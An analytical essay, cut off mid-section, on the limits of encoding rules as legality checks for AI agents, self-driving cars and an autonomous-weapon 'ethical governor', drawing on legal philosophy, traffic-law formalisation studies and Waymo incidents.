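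Incomplete contracts work reasonably well between people because people fill the gaps using a wider structure outside the text. A new airline clerk whose contract doesn't mention volcanoes knows roughly what the airline owes a passenger stranded by an eruption, or at least whom to ask. A fixed set of rules lacks this structure, so someone has to write down every part of it that the check needs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could fill gaps as people do.

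### When a term has no settled meaning

A rulebook may contain the relevant predicate and still fail to settle a case, because nobody has decided whether the word applies to it. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of *open texture* in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the world determine whether the predicate applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, and a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation.

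Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people who need a boundary can agree on one, such as 1.835 metres, and an airline can decide that a "long delay" means three hours. Waismann thought that open texture can't be removed this way, because nobody knows in advance where the doubt will arise. As Margalit summarises Waismann's reasoning in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can determine a term's use in all possible situations, because we can't envisage them all.

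Shapiro and Roberts observe that doubt about what a word means often appears when something that speakers took for granted stops being true. "Mother" was clear as long as the woman who produced the egg was always the woman who carried the child. "Cancelled" was clear at the airline as long as a flight either went to its destination or didn't go at all.

Philosophers disagree about how widely this applies. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that Waismann did not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge, so some of his cases may have answers that people don't know. Many philosophers also exempt words such as "gold", because they think science will discover what those words refer to. Neither point helps much with "cancelled", because an airline made up that category for its own purposes and no discovery about the diverted plane will show whether it belongs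 there.

*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the best-known legal example, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In the penumbra, logic cannot settle a case, because someone first has to decide whether the word applies, and a sound decision depends partly on what the law ought to be.

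A legality check, though, receives facts that someone has already labelled. An employee in the airline's control room chooses "open", "delayed" or "cancelled" from a menu, and the check reads that choice. She makes the decision that Hart described, but she is probably thinking about aircraft and crews, not refunds. The check then returns a definite verdict, with no sign that the case was debatable.

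A precise predicate can make matters worse. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes, describes a judge who looks for what past vehicle cases have in common. All involved things that people normally use on land, have four wheels and can carry a person. A judge who used those features as the test would ban wheelchairs from the park and let helicopters land there. A programmer who derives a predicate from old cases can easily make the same mistake.

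### When a clear rule defeats its purpose

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied to Hart with the case of citizens who want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the ban on vehicles excludes the truck without asking what the ban is for. He thought this was true of easy cases as well. In his view, a noisy car seems obviously forbidden only because it would defeat the ban's purpose whether that purpose was quiet or pedestrian safety.

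Fuller's other example applies more directly to a program. A law forbids sleeping in a railway station. At three in the morning, a passenger waiting for a late train sits upright, snoring gently. Another man has brought a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. A program that checks whether a person is asleep would fine the passenger and release the man with the pillow. Fuller asked whether a judge who released the passenger and fined the other man would be disloyal to the law.

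Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, accepts that conflicts between a rule's wording and its purpose are real but rejects Fuller's explanation of them. The truck is an awkward example, since something fixed to a pedestal may no longer count as a vehicle. The sleeping passenger is a better one, because he is clearly asleep. Another good example is the American case *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a man murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance, as the wording of the law on wills allowed. These examples are troubling because the words have a clear meaning apart from the purpose. If the citizens had wanted to plant poppies instead, the ban on vehicles would not have come up, because poppies are not vehicles.

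If the purpose is encoded too, it can misfire like any other rule. In the earlier *Formalism* (1988), Schauer argued that a purpose can adapt to strange cases only while nobody has reduced it to a fixed set of words. Suppose the ban on vehicles is meant to keep the park quiet for the pleasure of the town's residents. If an Olympic champion comes home and only the park has room for her motorcade, excluding the cars would keep the park quiet but spoil the residents' pleasure. Similarly, suppose an airline replaced its ban on refunds for flown trips with "refund only customers who have received no travel". The passenger whose plane turned back would get a refund, but the airline would still refuse one who had reached a connecting airport and could get no further.

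### When two rules conflict

The admission formula gives deny rules precedence, so the program does not move the passenger with the basic economy ticket. The verdict is definite, but the designers chose the order of precedence before anyone had thought of this pair of rules. The check can also only block actions, so when a duty conflicts with a prohibition, it enforces only the prohibition.

Such conflicts can stay hidden for years because both rules rarely apply at the same time. Software can search for them in advance. According to Yu and colleagues, Progent includes an automated solver that finds rules with overlapping conditions. A similar tool could show that the closure notice and the ban on changes both apply to stranded basic economy passengers. Managers would still have to decide which rule should take precedence. The tool can also compare only encoded rules, so it would miss this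 conflict if the closure notice existed only as an email to staff.

### Adding facts and exceptions

The obvious reply to the argument from identical facts is to record more facts, and this works well in the closure example. The database already contains each booking's airports, so the airline can remove the 340 false denials by adding only a list of closed airports and a permit rule that uses it. Recording the fare each passenger paid removes the 60 false permissions.

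Rules are harder to write for situations that nobody has met yet. A rule that checks whether the airport is open may not account for a flood that blocks the only road to it, or for a closure today when the customer's flight leaves in three months. An exception for the later flight is easy to write once somebody thinks of it, but each new yes-or-no predicate doubles the number of possible combinations. Six predicates have 64 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. An author can cover most of them with general rules, but can't consider each one.

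An extra fact can't make the best possible rulebook worse, because its author can ignore the fact, but authors sometimes use it badly. Ravindran and Deochake wrote rules to decide which of 16 tools, half of them malicious, an agent may install. The rules judged 88% of the tools correctly when they used the tools' descriptions, records of their requests to the operating system and the effects seen in trial runs. Adding source code analysis exposed more dangerous behaviour, but it also led the rules to block more harmless tools whose code had powerful functions for legitimate reasons.

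Ravindran and Deochake wrote these rules in a logic language whose solver always derives the same verdict from the same facts. They warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness", and that a missing exception or fact can still lead to a wrong decision. They recommend further tests, including scenarios written by people who did not write the rules. Outsiders will think of some things the rule writers missed, so their tests can reveal gaps, but a rulebook that passes may still be incomplete.

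### Keeping the domain narrow

A designer can also try to make surprises rarer by narrowing the agent's task. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, notes that open texture seems not to affect statements about closed sets. No unexpected new case can arise for the statement "All US Supreme Court justices before 1981 were men". A company can partly approximate a closed set by limiting the agent to one kind of booking, a few tools and customers with verified accounts.

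This reduces the number of features that can matter and limits the harm from a wrong verdict, but outside events can still change the right answer. The ash cloud did so for 340 requests, even though it involved no new tool, type of customer or kind of booking. A self-driving car is much more exposed to such events because it can't choose what it meets on the road.

Benchmarks are narrower than the jobs they simulate. In τ²-bench, an agent deals with little beyond a database and a customer's script, so its task resembles McCarthy's river-crossing puzzle, in which everyone agrees that there is no bridge. This probably helps explain why checks stop nearly all the violations in published tests. Those results are good evidence of how well checks work on an ordinary day at an airline, but weak evidence of how well they would work during a closure.

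### Accepting some errors

Another reply is that the errors are real but worth accepting, because customers and staff can predict what the agent will do. Suppose the airline's check handles 1,000 requests a day and makes mistakes only on one closure day a year. Its 400 errors are then about 0.1% of the year's verdicts. This average is a little misleading, since all the errors fall on the same day and most of them affect people who are stranded.

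Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it fits badly. A minimum driving age of 16 excludes some responsible 15-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, admits a bear. If decision-makers corrected every such result, the rule would be only a rule of thumb. Even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly today may fit badly in circumstances that nobody could have imagined when writing it.

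Schauer considers the arguments from certainty and predictability "frequently overstated" and puts more weight on rules as a way of allocating power. For example, a police officer may measure a driver's speed and issue a fine, but she may not set the speed limit. The allocation of power is a better defence of legality checks than predictability. If a language model could set aside an airline's refund policy whenever the policy's purpose seemed to require it, a customer could deceive the model into doing so. Holding the model to the text keeps that power with the airline's managers, but it also leads to some refusals that they would have reversed.

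The argument justifies keeping the decision away from the agent, but someone else should still be able to make it. A driver can contest her fine before a judge, and the stranded customer similarly needs someone at the airline with the authority to overrule the check.

### Choosing between rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from a *standard*, such as "drive safely", whose content someone works out when a case arises. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. How often a kind of case recurs therefore matters a great deal. If $F_R$ and $F_S$ are the costs of creating a rule and a standard, and $c_R$ and $c_S$ are the costs of applying each of them once, the rule is cheaper when the number of cases $n$ satisfies

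$$n > \frac{F_R - F_S}{c_S - c_R}$$

Suppose an airline needs 40 hours to write and test a rule for closed airports, and a staff member needs ten minutes to decide each request under the standard "refund customers whom the closure prevents from travelling". If creating the standard and running the rule take almost no time, the rule saves as much time as it took to make after 240 requests. A single closure with 340 requests would justify the rule, although the airport may reopen before the airline finishes it. An event that affects a dozen passengers every ten years would not justify writing a rule.

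Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from how detailed the law should be. A detailed rule may fit individual cases better than a crude standard. The complaint that rules cover too much or too little is therefore often about simple rules, and an airline can partly address it by writing more detailed rules for its common cases.

The calculation needs an estimate of how often a case will occur, and nobody has one for a truly unforeseen case. McCarthy made a similar point against using probabilities to solve the qualification problem. People settle on the normal reading of a situation before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

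An airline can still use rules for common requests and have staff apply a standard to the rest, but the program must then recognise which requests to send to staff. It could send every request that no permit rule covers. Staff would then receive requests from the 340 customers at the closed airport, and also from the 360 who had merely changed their minds. They would never see the bookings of the 60 passengers in free business-class seats, because those bookings satisfy an existing rule.

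## How do formal traffic rules cope with unusual situations on the road?

A system that refuses to cancel a booking leaves it unchanged, but a car has no such neutral option, because stopping in moving traffic is itself an action, sometimes a dangerous or illegal one. The facts needed to check a rule are also harder to get, since no database records whether a gap is large enough or a lane is blocked. Researchers have nevertheless turned a good part of German motorway law into formulas. One short rule shows how they do it and what the formulas leave out.

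### The safe-distance rule as an inequality

Section 4(1) of Germany's road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 2022), generally requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly, but does not give a numerical distance.

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) worked from the regulations, an international road traffic convention, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They first restated each rule in precise ordinary language, which lawyers could check, then identified the predicates it needed and combined them into a logical formula.

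The central predicate is an inequality. Write $v_f$ and $v_l$ for the speeds of the following and the leading car, $b_f$ and $b_l$ for how hard each can brake, and $t$ for the follower's reaction time. A car that brakes steadily from speed $v$ travels $v^2/2b$ before it stops. The argument then takes three steps:

1. The leading car stops after $v_l^2/2b_l$.
2. The follower covers $v_f t$ before it reacts and another $v_f^2/2b_f$ while braking.
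3. The follower stops behind the leader if the gap $d$ makes up the difference:

$$d > v_f t + \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}$$

This compares only where the two cars stop, and they might in principle collide before then. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the leading car can brake harder than the follower. If so, once the gap starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the follower has stopped, so it is enough to check the final positions.

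They set the follower's braking at 10.0 m/s², the leader's at 10.5 m/s² and the reaction time at 0.3 seconds. If both cars are travelling at 120 km/h, or 33.3 m/s, the required gap is

$$10.00 + 55.56 - 52.91 = 12.65 \text{ metres}$$

That is under three car lengths, because the two braking distances almost cancel out and a computer reacts quickly. If the leader is driving at only 80 km/h, the required gap rises to 42 metres.

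The complete rule adds the circumstances in which the inequality applies:

$$G\big(\text{SameLane} \land \text{InFront} \land \neg O_{[0,3]}(\text{CutIn} \land P\,\neg\text{CutIn}) \rightarrow \text{SafeDistance}\big)$$

$G$ means "at all times", $O_{[0,3]}$ means "at some moment in the last three seconds", and $P$ means "at the previous moment". $O$ and $P$ work like the ONCE and PREVIOUS operators in the rules for AI agents, and together they identify the start of a cut-in. If another car cuts into the gap, the follower has three seconds to restore the distance before it breaks the rule, although Section 4(1) does not mention cut-ins or a three-second period.

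### One sentence of law, several distances

Other researchers have interpreted the same sentence differently. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) implements it as a three-second rule, a recommended practice in the United States, where its driving data came from. The German regulations give a figure in one special case. According to the official text from the legal publisher juris, certain vehicles without winter tyres must not exceed 50 km/h in wintry conditions and must keep a gap in metres of at least half their speed in km/h.

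The table gives the required gap when both cars drive at the same speed. The second and third rows change one value in the inequality.

| Reading of the rule | At 50 km/h | At 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality with the published values | 5 m | 13 m |
| Reaction time of 1 second | 14 m | 36 m |
| Follower can brake at only 7 m/s² | 9 m | 36 m |
| Half the speed in km/h | 25 m | Not applicable |
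| Three-second rule | 42 m | 100 m |

At 120 km/h, the largest figure is almost eight times the smallest. A check can apply any of these readings without a logical error. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016) give a machine-checked proof that their program tests safe distances correctly, but they note that the international convention doesn't clearly define how large a safe distance is. Like the soundness theorem for the airline's rules, the proof covers only the encoded rule.

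Maierhofer and colleagues ran their formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly on German motorways. Only 62.92% kept the safe distance, and 36.56% obeyed every rule tested. Many of the safe-distance violations may be ordinary tailgating. Some may come from drivers who close in on a slower car before changing lanes, when the required gap is much larger. A car that strictly follows the formula will behave differently from many of the drivers around it.

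### What the formula leaves out

The inequality treats braking as a known constant. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, point out that nobody has clearly defined how to estimate maximum braking, which can change with the road surface. The table shows that if worn tyres or rain reduce the follower's braking from 10 to 7 m/s², the required gap at 120 km/h nearly triples, but a check that still uses 10 m/s² will approve a gap of 13 metres.

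The formula also drops the words "as a rule", apart from the allowance for cut-ins. Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center kept them, in a paper for the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023). Their lawyers named convoys and moving off after a wait in traffic as exceptions, but could not list them all. The researchers therefore wrote the rule twice:

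- The car has certainly **obeyed** the rule if it keeps enough distance whenever neither vehicle belongs to a convoy.
- The car has certainly **broken** the rule if it keeps too little distance, neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and they are moving faster than 10 m/s.

Suppose an ordinary car follows another too closely at 5 m/s (18 km/h). The first test can't certify that it obeyed the rule and the second can't certify a violation, so the program leaves the case open. This is more honest than giving a definite verdict based on a guess about "as a rule". The designer can have the car treat an open case as a reason to fall back, while a court or an engineer reviewing a recording can look at the circumstances.

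The second sentence of Section 4(1) forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. Maierhofer and colleagues encode it separately. If no vehicle is ahead in the lane, any braking harder than 2 m/s² counts as unnecessary. If there is one at a safe distance, the car may not brake more than 2 m/s² harder than that vehicle does. Nearly 95% of the recorded vehicles complied. However, the formula considers only other vehicles, so a car that brakes hard for a deer on an empty road violates it. A court would probably not find a violation. If a check enforced the formula before each manoeuvre, it would wrongly block the braking, which could kill someone.

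Westhofen and colleagues identified more than 160 relevant provisions in the motorway rules as a whole and formalised 111 of them. Of these 111, 62% were formalised completely. The rest depend on terms that the researchers could define only in part or not at all, and about half of those terms were vague legal concepts. The project needed more than 600 terms, half of which name things that the researchers assumed the car could observe.

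Errors can also arise when the car's perception system and the law define the same word differently. For example, an engineer may train a camera system to recognise vehicles from pictures of things with wheels on roads, while a lawyer also counts a tram as a vehicle. The car then doesn't apply a rule about vehicles to the tram, even though the rule is worded correctly. Westhofen and colleagues call the task of matching the machine's concepts to the lawyer's the *congruence problem*. They concluded from their experience that a perfect match is impossible for traffic rules.

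### Crossing a solid line to pass a blocked lane

A van has broken down in a narrow street and fills the lane. A solid white line separates the lane from oncoming traffic. The car behind can wait, perhaps for hours, or cross the line.

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 rules drawn from German court decisions on crossing solid lines. A driver may not cross one to pass a car waiting to turn left, to reach a driveway, or to pursue someone who has committed a harmless offence. A driver may cross a line between lanes "only in exceptional cases", but may cross one that only marks the edge of the carriageway. Austria's supreme court (OGH, 1968) held that a driver may cross a solid line if there is no other way past an obstacle, but only with very special care, which may include warning signals or having somebody direct the car.

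Where deny rules override permit rules, the exception has to go inside the deny rule, or the program has to evaluate the exception first and let it switch the deny rule off. In simplified form:

$$\text{Deny}(\text{cross}) \leftarrow \text{SolidLine} \land \neg\text{Exception}$$

$$\text{Exception} \leftarrow \text{LaneBlocked} \land \text{BrokenDown} \land \text{OncomingLaneClear}$$

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2025) worked with legal experts to encode 25 German traffic rules using the second method in *Enhancing Transparency and Compliance in Automated Decision-Making*. The exception they describe applies when an obstacle or stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane and nobody can predict how soon it will clear. The driver may then use the oncoming lane if this is safe and nothing is coming.

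The encoded version requires the obstacle to be a vehicle, so a fallen tree would not qualify. It has a predicate for an "inoperative" vehicle but none for how long the blockage will last. It also reduces "safe" to having no oncoming vehicle, which leaves out a pedestrian stepping from behind the van.

The rule depends mainly on the word "inoperative". A van with a flat battery and a van waiting to turn left can both be stopped in the same position, but a driver may cross the line only to pass the first. The car has to infer the difference from hazard lights, an open bonnet, a gap ahead of the van or how long it has been there. None of these is conclusive, since a delivery driver, for example, may switch on hazard lights and return within a minute.

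The check for oncoming traffic has a more serious weakness. Wang and colleagues use Prolog, a logic programming language, and their system treats any fact it has not retrieved as false. If a search for oncoming vehicles fails, the system therefore treats the road as clear of them. The missing fare class led to the same kind of error, but here the false permission can send a car into oncoming traffic.

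A safer rule would require a positive observation, such as "the car has seen enough of the oncoming lane to know that it is clear". If the manoeuvre takes eight seconds and oncoming traffic travels at 50 km/h, an oncoming vehicle covers 111 metres in that time. The car must therefore see at least that far beyond the point where it returns to its own lane. The broken-down van may block this view until the car has moved partly across the line.

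Hidden vehicles are hardly a problem in Wang and colleagues' tests, because each of the 60 computer-generated scenarios comes with a detailed description of the scene. A language model proposed an action and searched for facts, and the Prolog program determined whether the action was allowed. With GPT-4o, 95.8% of the chosen actions were right, compared with 82.1% when the model received the rules as text and decided alone. The logical check did worse than the model alone in only one kind of scenario, where the right action was to overtake. Faulty searches for facts caused most of these errors.

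### Why obeying the listed rules is not enough

Even a perfect encoding of the rules on solid lines and safe distances would not cover all of traffic law. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken (2017) examined Dutch law and found most of the features that make law hard to program: exceptions, conflicting rules, vague and open-textured terms, rule changes, and a need for common sense.

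Dutch law also imposes a general duty alongside its specific traffic rules. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act forbids behaviour that causes or could cause danger on the road, or that obstructs or could obstruct traffic. A car that keeps to the speed limit, stays in its lane and has priority can still break Article 5 by not slowing down as it passes children chasing a ball. Stopping can also break Article 5, even where no specific rule forbids it.

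In the admission formula, Article 5 is a deny rule that applies to every manoeuvre, but nobody can write out its predicate in full. Engineers can only encode particular dangers and obstructions, as Maierhofer and colleagues do for the similar German duty. One of their rules forbids a car to drive 15 m/s or more below the speed that the limits and conditions allow, unless a slow vehicle is ahead. Another forbids it to move into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead is about to join from a ramp. Both are sensible instances of the duty not to obstruct others, but neither would help a car that is blocking a fire engine.

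Prakken asks how to make a car's behaviour conform to the law, which is a broader question than how to make it consult a rulebook. He considers three approaches to designing such a car, and asks how much it would gain from methods for reasoning with exceptions, competing arguments and earlier cases. Such methods can represent the broken-down van as an exception, or compare it with vans in past judgments, but a person or another system must still identify which features of the scene matter.

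The British rules raise the same difficulty in plainer words. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, encoded the Highway Code's rules for junctions. Rule 171 obliges a driver to stop behind the line at a stop sign, which is easy to test, and then to wait for "a safe gap in the traffic", which is hard to test. Other rules only call for extra care. The researchers note that people know how to apply such wording, but a machine may need additional rules to supply the common sense. Their system assumes that the sensors are right.

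### Translating traffic law with language models

Writing formulas by hand is slow, so several groups now have language models draft them. Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, translate their 20 solid-line rules into Prolog using three methods. The first gave the model 19 worked examples and the rule in ordinary English. The second used the same examples but put the rule in stricter, more logical English. The third gave no examples but had the model work in four stages: identify who may or may not do what, describe the traffic scene, map it to logic and write the code. People then judged whether each result would run and was faithful to the rule.

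| Method | Correct rules | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages | 15 of 20 | 25% |
| Ordinary English with examples | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| Stricter English with examples | 11 of 20 | 45% |

With only 20 rules, the four-stage method's lead could be due to chance. Seven rules were right under all three methods, and 17 were right under at least one. The four-stage method failed on two rules that the stricter English got right, so it was not better on every rule.

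Some small mistakes would have large effects. In a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left, one translation wrote "and", so the rule would never apply to a lane for only one of the two. Other failures reflect the content of the law. No method captured the rule that a driver must not even begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. All the methods also failed on a rule that a pedestrian may trust that no car will come from the left in the oncoming lane. This rule states what one person may expect of others, and a format built around permitting and prohibiting manoeuvres has no obvious place for it.

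Even the translations marked correct may not be ready to use. The model tended to turn a phrase such as "safe distance" into a predicate of the same name without defining what distance is safe. It turned instructions such as "stop until the light turns green" into fixed prohibitions, because Prolog has no built-in representation of time. It also didn't consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

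Newer models would probably make fewer logical errors, but they can't find a braking constant or a priority order in a text that contains neither. Somebody with legal authority still has to choose these, and that choice is easy to overlook when the code already runs. Wang and colleagues also used a model to draft their formulas, but they started from legal experts' structured descriptions and reviewed every result.

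### Breaking the least important rule

When every available manoeuvre breaks some rule, a check that can only allow or refuse cannot identify the best one. Engineers therefore rank the rules and let the car choose the manoeuvre whose violations are least serious under that ranking. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes such rankings, known as *rulebooks*, as a way to choose the lesser evil, for example by crossing a line to avoid an obstacle.

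The usual comparison is *lexicographic*, which means that it works like alphabetical order. The planner measures how badly each manoeuvre violates each rule, and compares two manoeuvres on the highest-ranked rule first. It looks at the next rule only if they are equal on that one. No amount of benefit lower down can outweigh a worse violation higher up. These invented figures show three ways to deal with the broken-down van:

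| Manoeuvre | Collision | Time outside the lane | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | No | 0 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Pass when the road is clear | No | 8 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Pass at once, into an oncoming car | Yes | 8 seconds | 0 seconds |

If avoiding collisions comes first, the third manoeuvre always ranks last. The choice between the others depends on the rest of the ranking. If lane-keeping ranks above delay, the car will wait, even for ten hours. With the opposite order, it will pass, even to save one second.

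*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with 12 ranked requirements. The car's speed and steering limits come first, followed by avoiding collisions, making way for an ambulance and keeping various distances. Staying in the lane is sixth, while not holding up traffic and keeping to a schedule are near the bottom. On a strict reading, this order would leave the car stuck indefinitely behind a van blocking its lane. Yet the paper includes an example in which the best path goes round a broken-down vehicle and returns to the lane. That result requires ranking progress above never leaving the lane, and somebody has to notice this before the car meets such an obstacle.

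Comparing thousands of possible paths on 12 rules takes time. To speed this up, Halder and colleagues sort the violations of each rule into a limited number of grades and combine each path's grades into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. An ordinary optimiser can then look for the path with the smallest number. Because two violations in the same grade count as equal, the planner may violate an important rule slightly more than necessary to satisfy a less important one.

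The method took an average of 0.38 seconds across 1,750 simulated scenarios. The standard approach, which optimises one rule after another, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of them. At one simulated junction, the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, and braked hard when another driver cut in. The planner assumed that other road users would keep their current speed, and it looked only three seconds ahead, which is too short for getting round a van through oncoming traffic.

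Ranking the rules determines what the car does, but not whether the law excuses a violation. In Sartor and colleagues' simulation, monitors record each possible violation, and a separate component decides whether it is punishable or falls under an exception. A car with a ranked rulebook could keep the same kind of record, so that its operator could see how often it breaks a lower-ranked rule to avoid breaking a higher-ranked one.

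*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a stricter check. A language model ranks several driving actions, such as slowing down in the current lane. A program then tests whether the car could carry out each action without colliding or breaking the encoded traffic rules, given a prediction of what other road users will do. The car takes the first action that passes. If none passes, it follows a prepared fail-safe plan. This is close to default deny, except that the car performs a safe manoeuvre instead of simply refusing to act. It works for one car as long as the fallback is safe where the car is.

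### Waymo cars at dark traffic lights

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has encountered unusual situations on public roads at a scale that simulations can't match. Its driving system relies heavily on trained neural networks, rather than on rules alone, to perceive the road, predict what others will do and choose a path. Its failures therefore don't directly test the formulas above, but some of those failures involve problems that a rule checker would also have.

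On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power failure that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, adding to the congestion. The company suspended its service until the next day.

The cars had a rule for dark traffic lights. Waymo explained a few days later that its system treats them as four-way stops, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. However, a car would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm its decision. The outage produced so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

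This can happen quickly. In an invented example, staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 40. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another half hour. The same staff would easily keep up with 15 requests a minute, so a test with one dark traffic light would not reveal the problem.

Waymo said it would revise its emergency procedures and give its cars specific information about power failures, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A car that sees one dark signal can't tell a broken lamp from a blackout, but the company can see when hundreds of cars are reporting dark signals. A formal rulebook could use this information too, for example to drop the request for confirmation during a known outage. The designer would first have to decide that crossing cautiously without confirmation is safer than leaving a car stationary in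 the junction.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

The school bus cases involved a common situation and a clear rule. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. In October 2025, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around the front of a stopped bus while children were getting off. The car had stopped at first. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from that angle.

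By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the school year began. Waymo had updated its software by 17 November, and in December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which consisted of that update. The district continued to report violations after the update. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation into the Austin cases.

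In the Atlanta case, the result of a rule check depends on what the predicate "the bus is signalling" returns when the car can't see the signals. If "not seen" counts as "false", the check permits the car to proceed. A better rule would use the SINCE operator. Once the car had seen the signals, or a stopped school bus with children nearby, it would have to wait until it saw that the signals were off. It would sometimes wait behind an empty parked bus, but that is a minor drawback compared with the risk to children.

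Stop signs and school buses need different rules. At a stop sign, a driver stops once and then goes when the way is clear. If an engineer reused that rule for school buses, the car would stop correctly but leave too early, and a test that checked only whether it stopped would miss the error.

As the violations after the update suggest, a corrected rule or a retrained network may handle the recorded cases and still fail when the bus stands at another angle, on a wider road or behind a truck. Replaying the 19 Austin cases would be a necessary test of a repair, but it would cover only arrangements of buses, cars and children that had already occurred.

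## Can rules decide whether an autonomous weapon may attack?

An autonomous weapon can usually hold its fire, a neutral option that a car in moving traffic lacks. The law of war also contains prohibitions that look easy to program, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, funded by the US Army, built a legality check for armed robots on this basis. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes the design and a prototype that ran in simulation. The governor is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

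### How the governor reaches a verdict

The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. Each proposal goes through three stages:

1. A program turns sensor data, mission orders and outside intelligence into logical statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" (an area where commanders have authorised attacks) or "target is near a cultural landmark".
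2. A second program tests prohibitions and obligations against these statements. Prohibitions come from the law of war or the rules of engagement. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, for example "Enemy convoys must be engaged".
3. A third program looks for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm to civilians and buildings within a limit.

Write $F$ for the prohibitions, $O$ for the obligations and $c$ for the proposal and the facts. Then

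$$\text{Fire}(c) \iff \bigwedge_{f \in F} \neg f(c) \;\land\; \bigvee_{o \in O} o(c) \;\land\; \text{HarmAcceptable}(c)$$

The robot may attack only if no prohibition is true and at least one obligation is true. This is close to the admission formula for the airline's rules, with obligations in place of permit rules. It is stricter than ordinary default deny, because the robot may not attack even a lawful target unless its orders require it.

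The governor reports which rule caused a veto, so that the robot or a commander can plan something else. Changing the encoded law of war requires special two-key permission, but the design allows an operator to override constraints. Arkin told Hyman, a technology journalist, that an override would send a message to military lawyers for later review, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

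### A convoy between a hospital and an apartment block

In one published simulation, a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs identifies an enemy convoy inside a kill zone. A hospital is to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The drone's control software proposes to attack, as it does for every enemy it identifies.

No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the order to engage convoys supplies the obligation. The third stage then depends on a number that somebody set before the flight, the *military necessity* of targets in the area. Here it is 2 on a scale of 5. A table, whose values the researchers call purely hypothetical, converts that number into a limit:

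| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The program starts with the most effective weapon, the bomb, and tries different release positions. It rejects those that would damage the hospital, because damaging hospitals is prohibited. It also rejects those that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would exceed the limit. It then finds a position that spares both buildings. The people in the taxi could die, but the program counts this as low collateral damage, so the drone is allowed to drop the bomb.

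The program tries a weaker weapon only if the stronger one has no acceptable position, so in this case it never checks the missiles. In the researchers' invented weapon data, the bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and can harm civilians up to 610 metres away. A Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and a radius of 6 metres. If the drone fired all four missiles and their chances were independent, they would have a 59% chance ($1 - 0.8^4$) of destroying the convoy, probably without damaging the taxi. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm when they choose a weapon. Whether that means accepting a 59% chance instead of 90% is a serious question, and the program's search order determines the answer.

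### Which predicates need judgment

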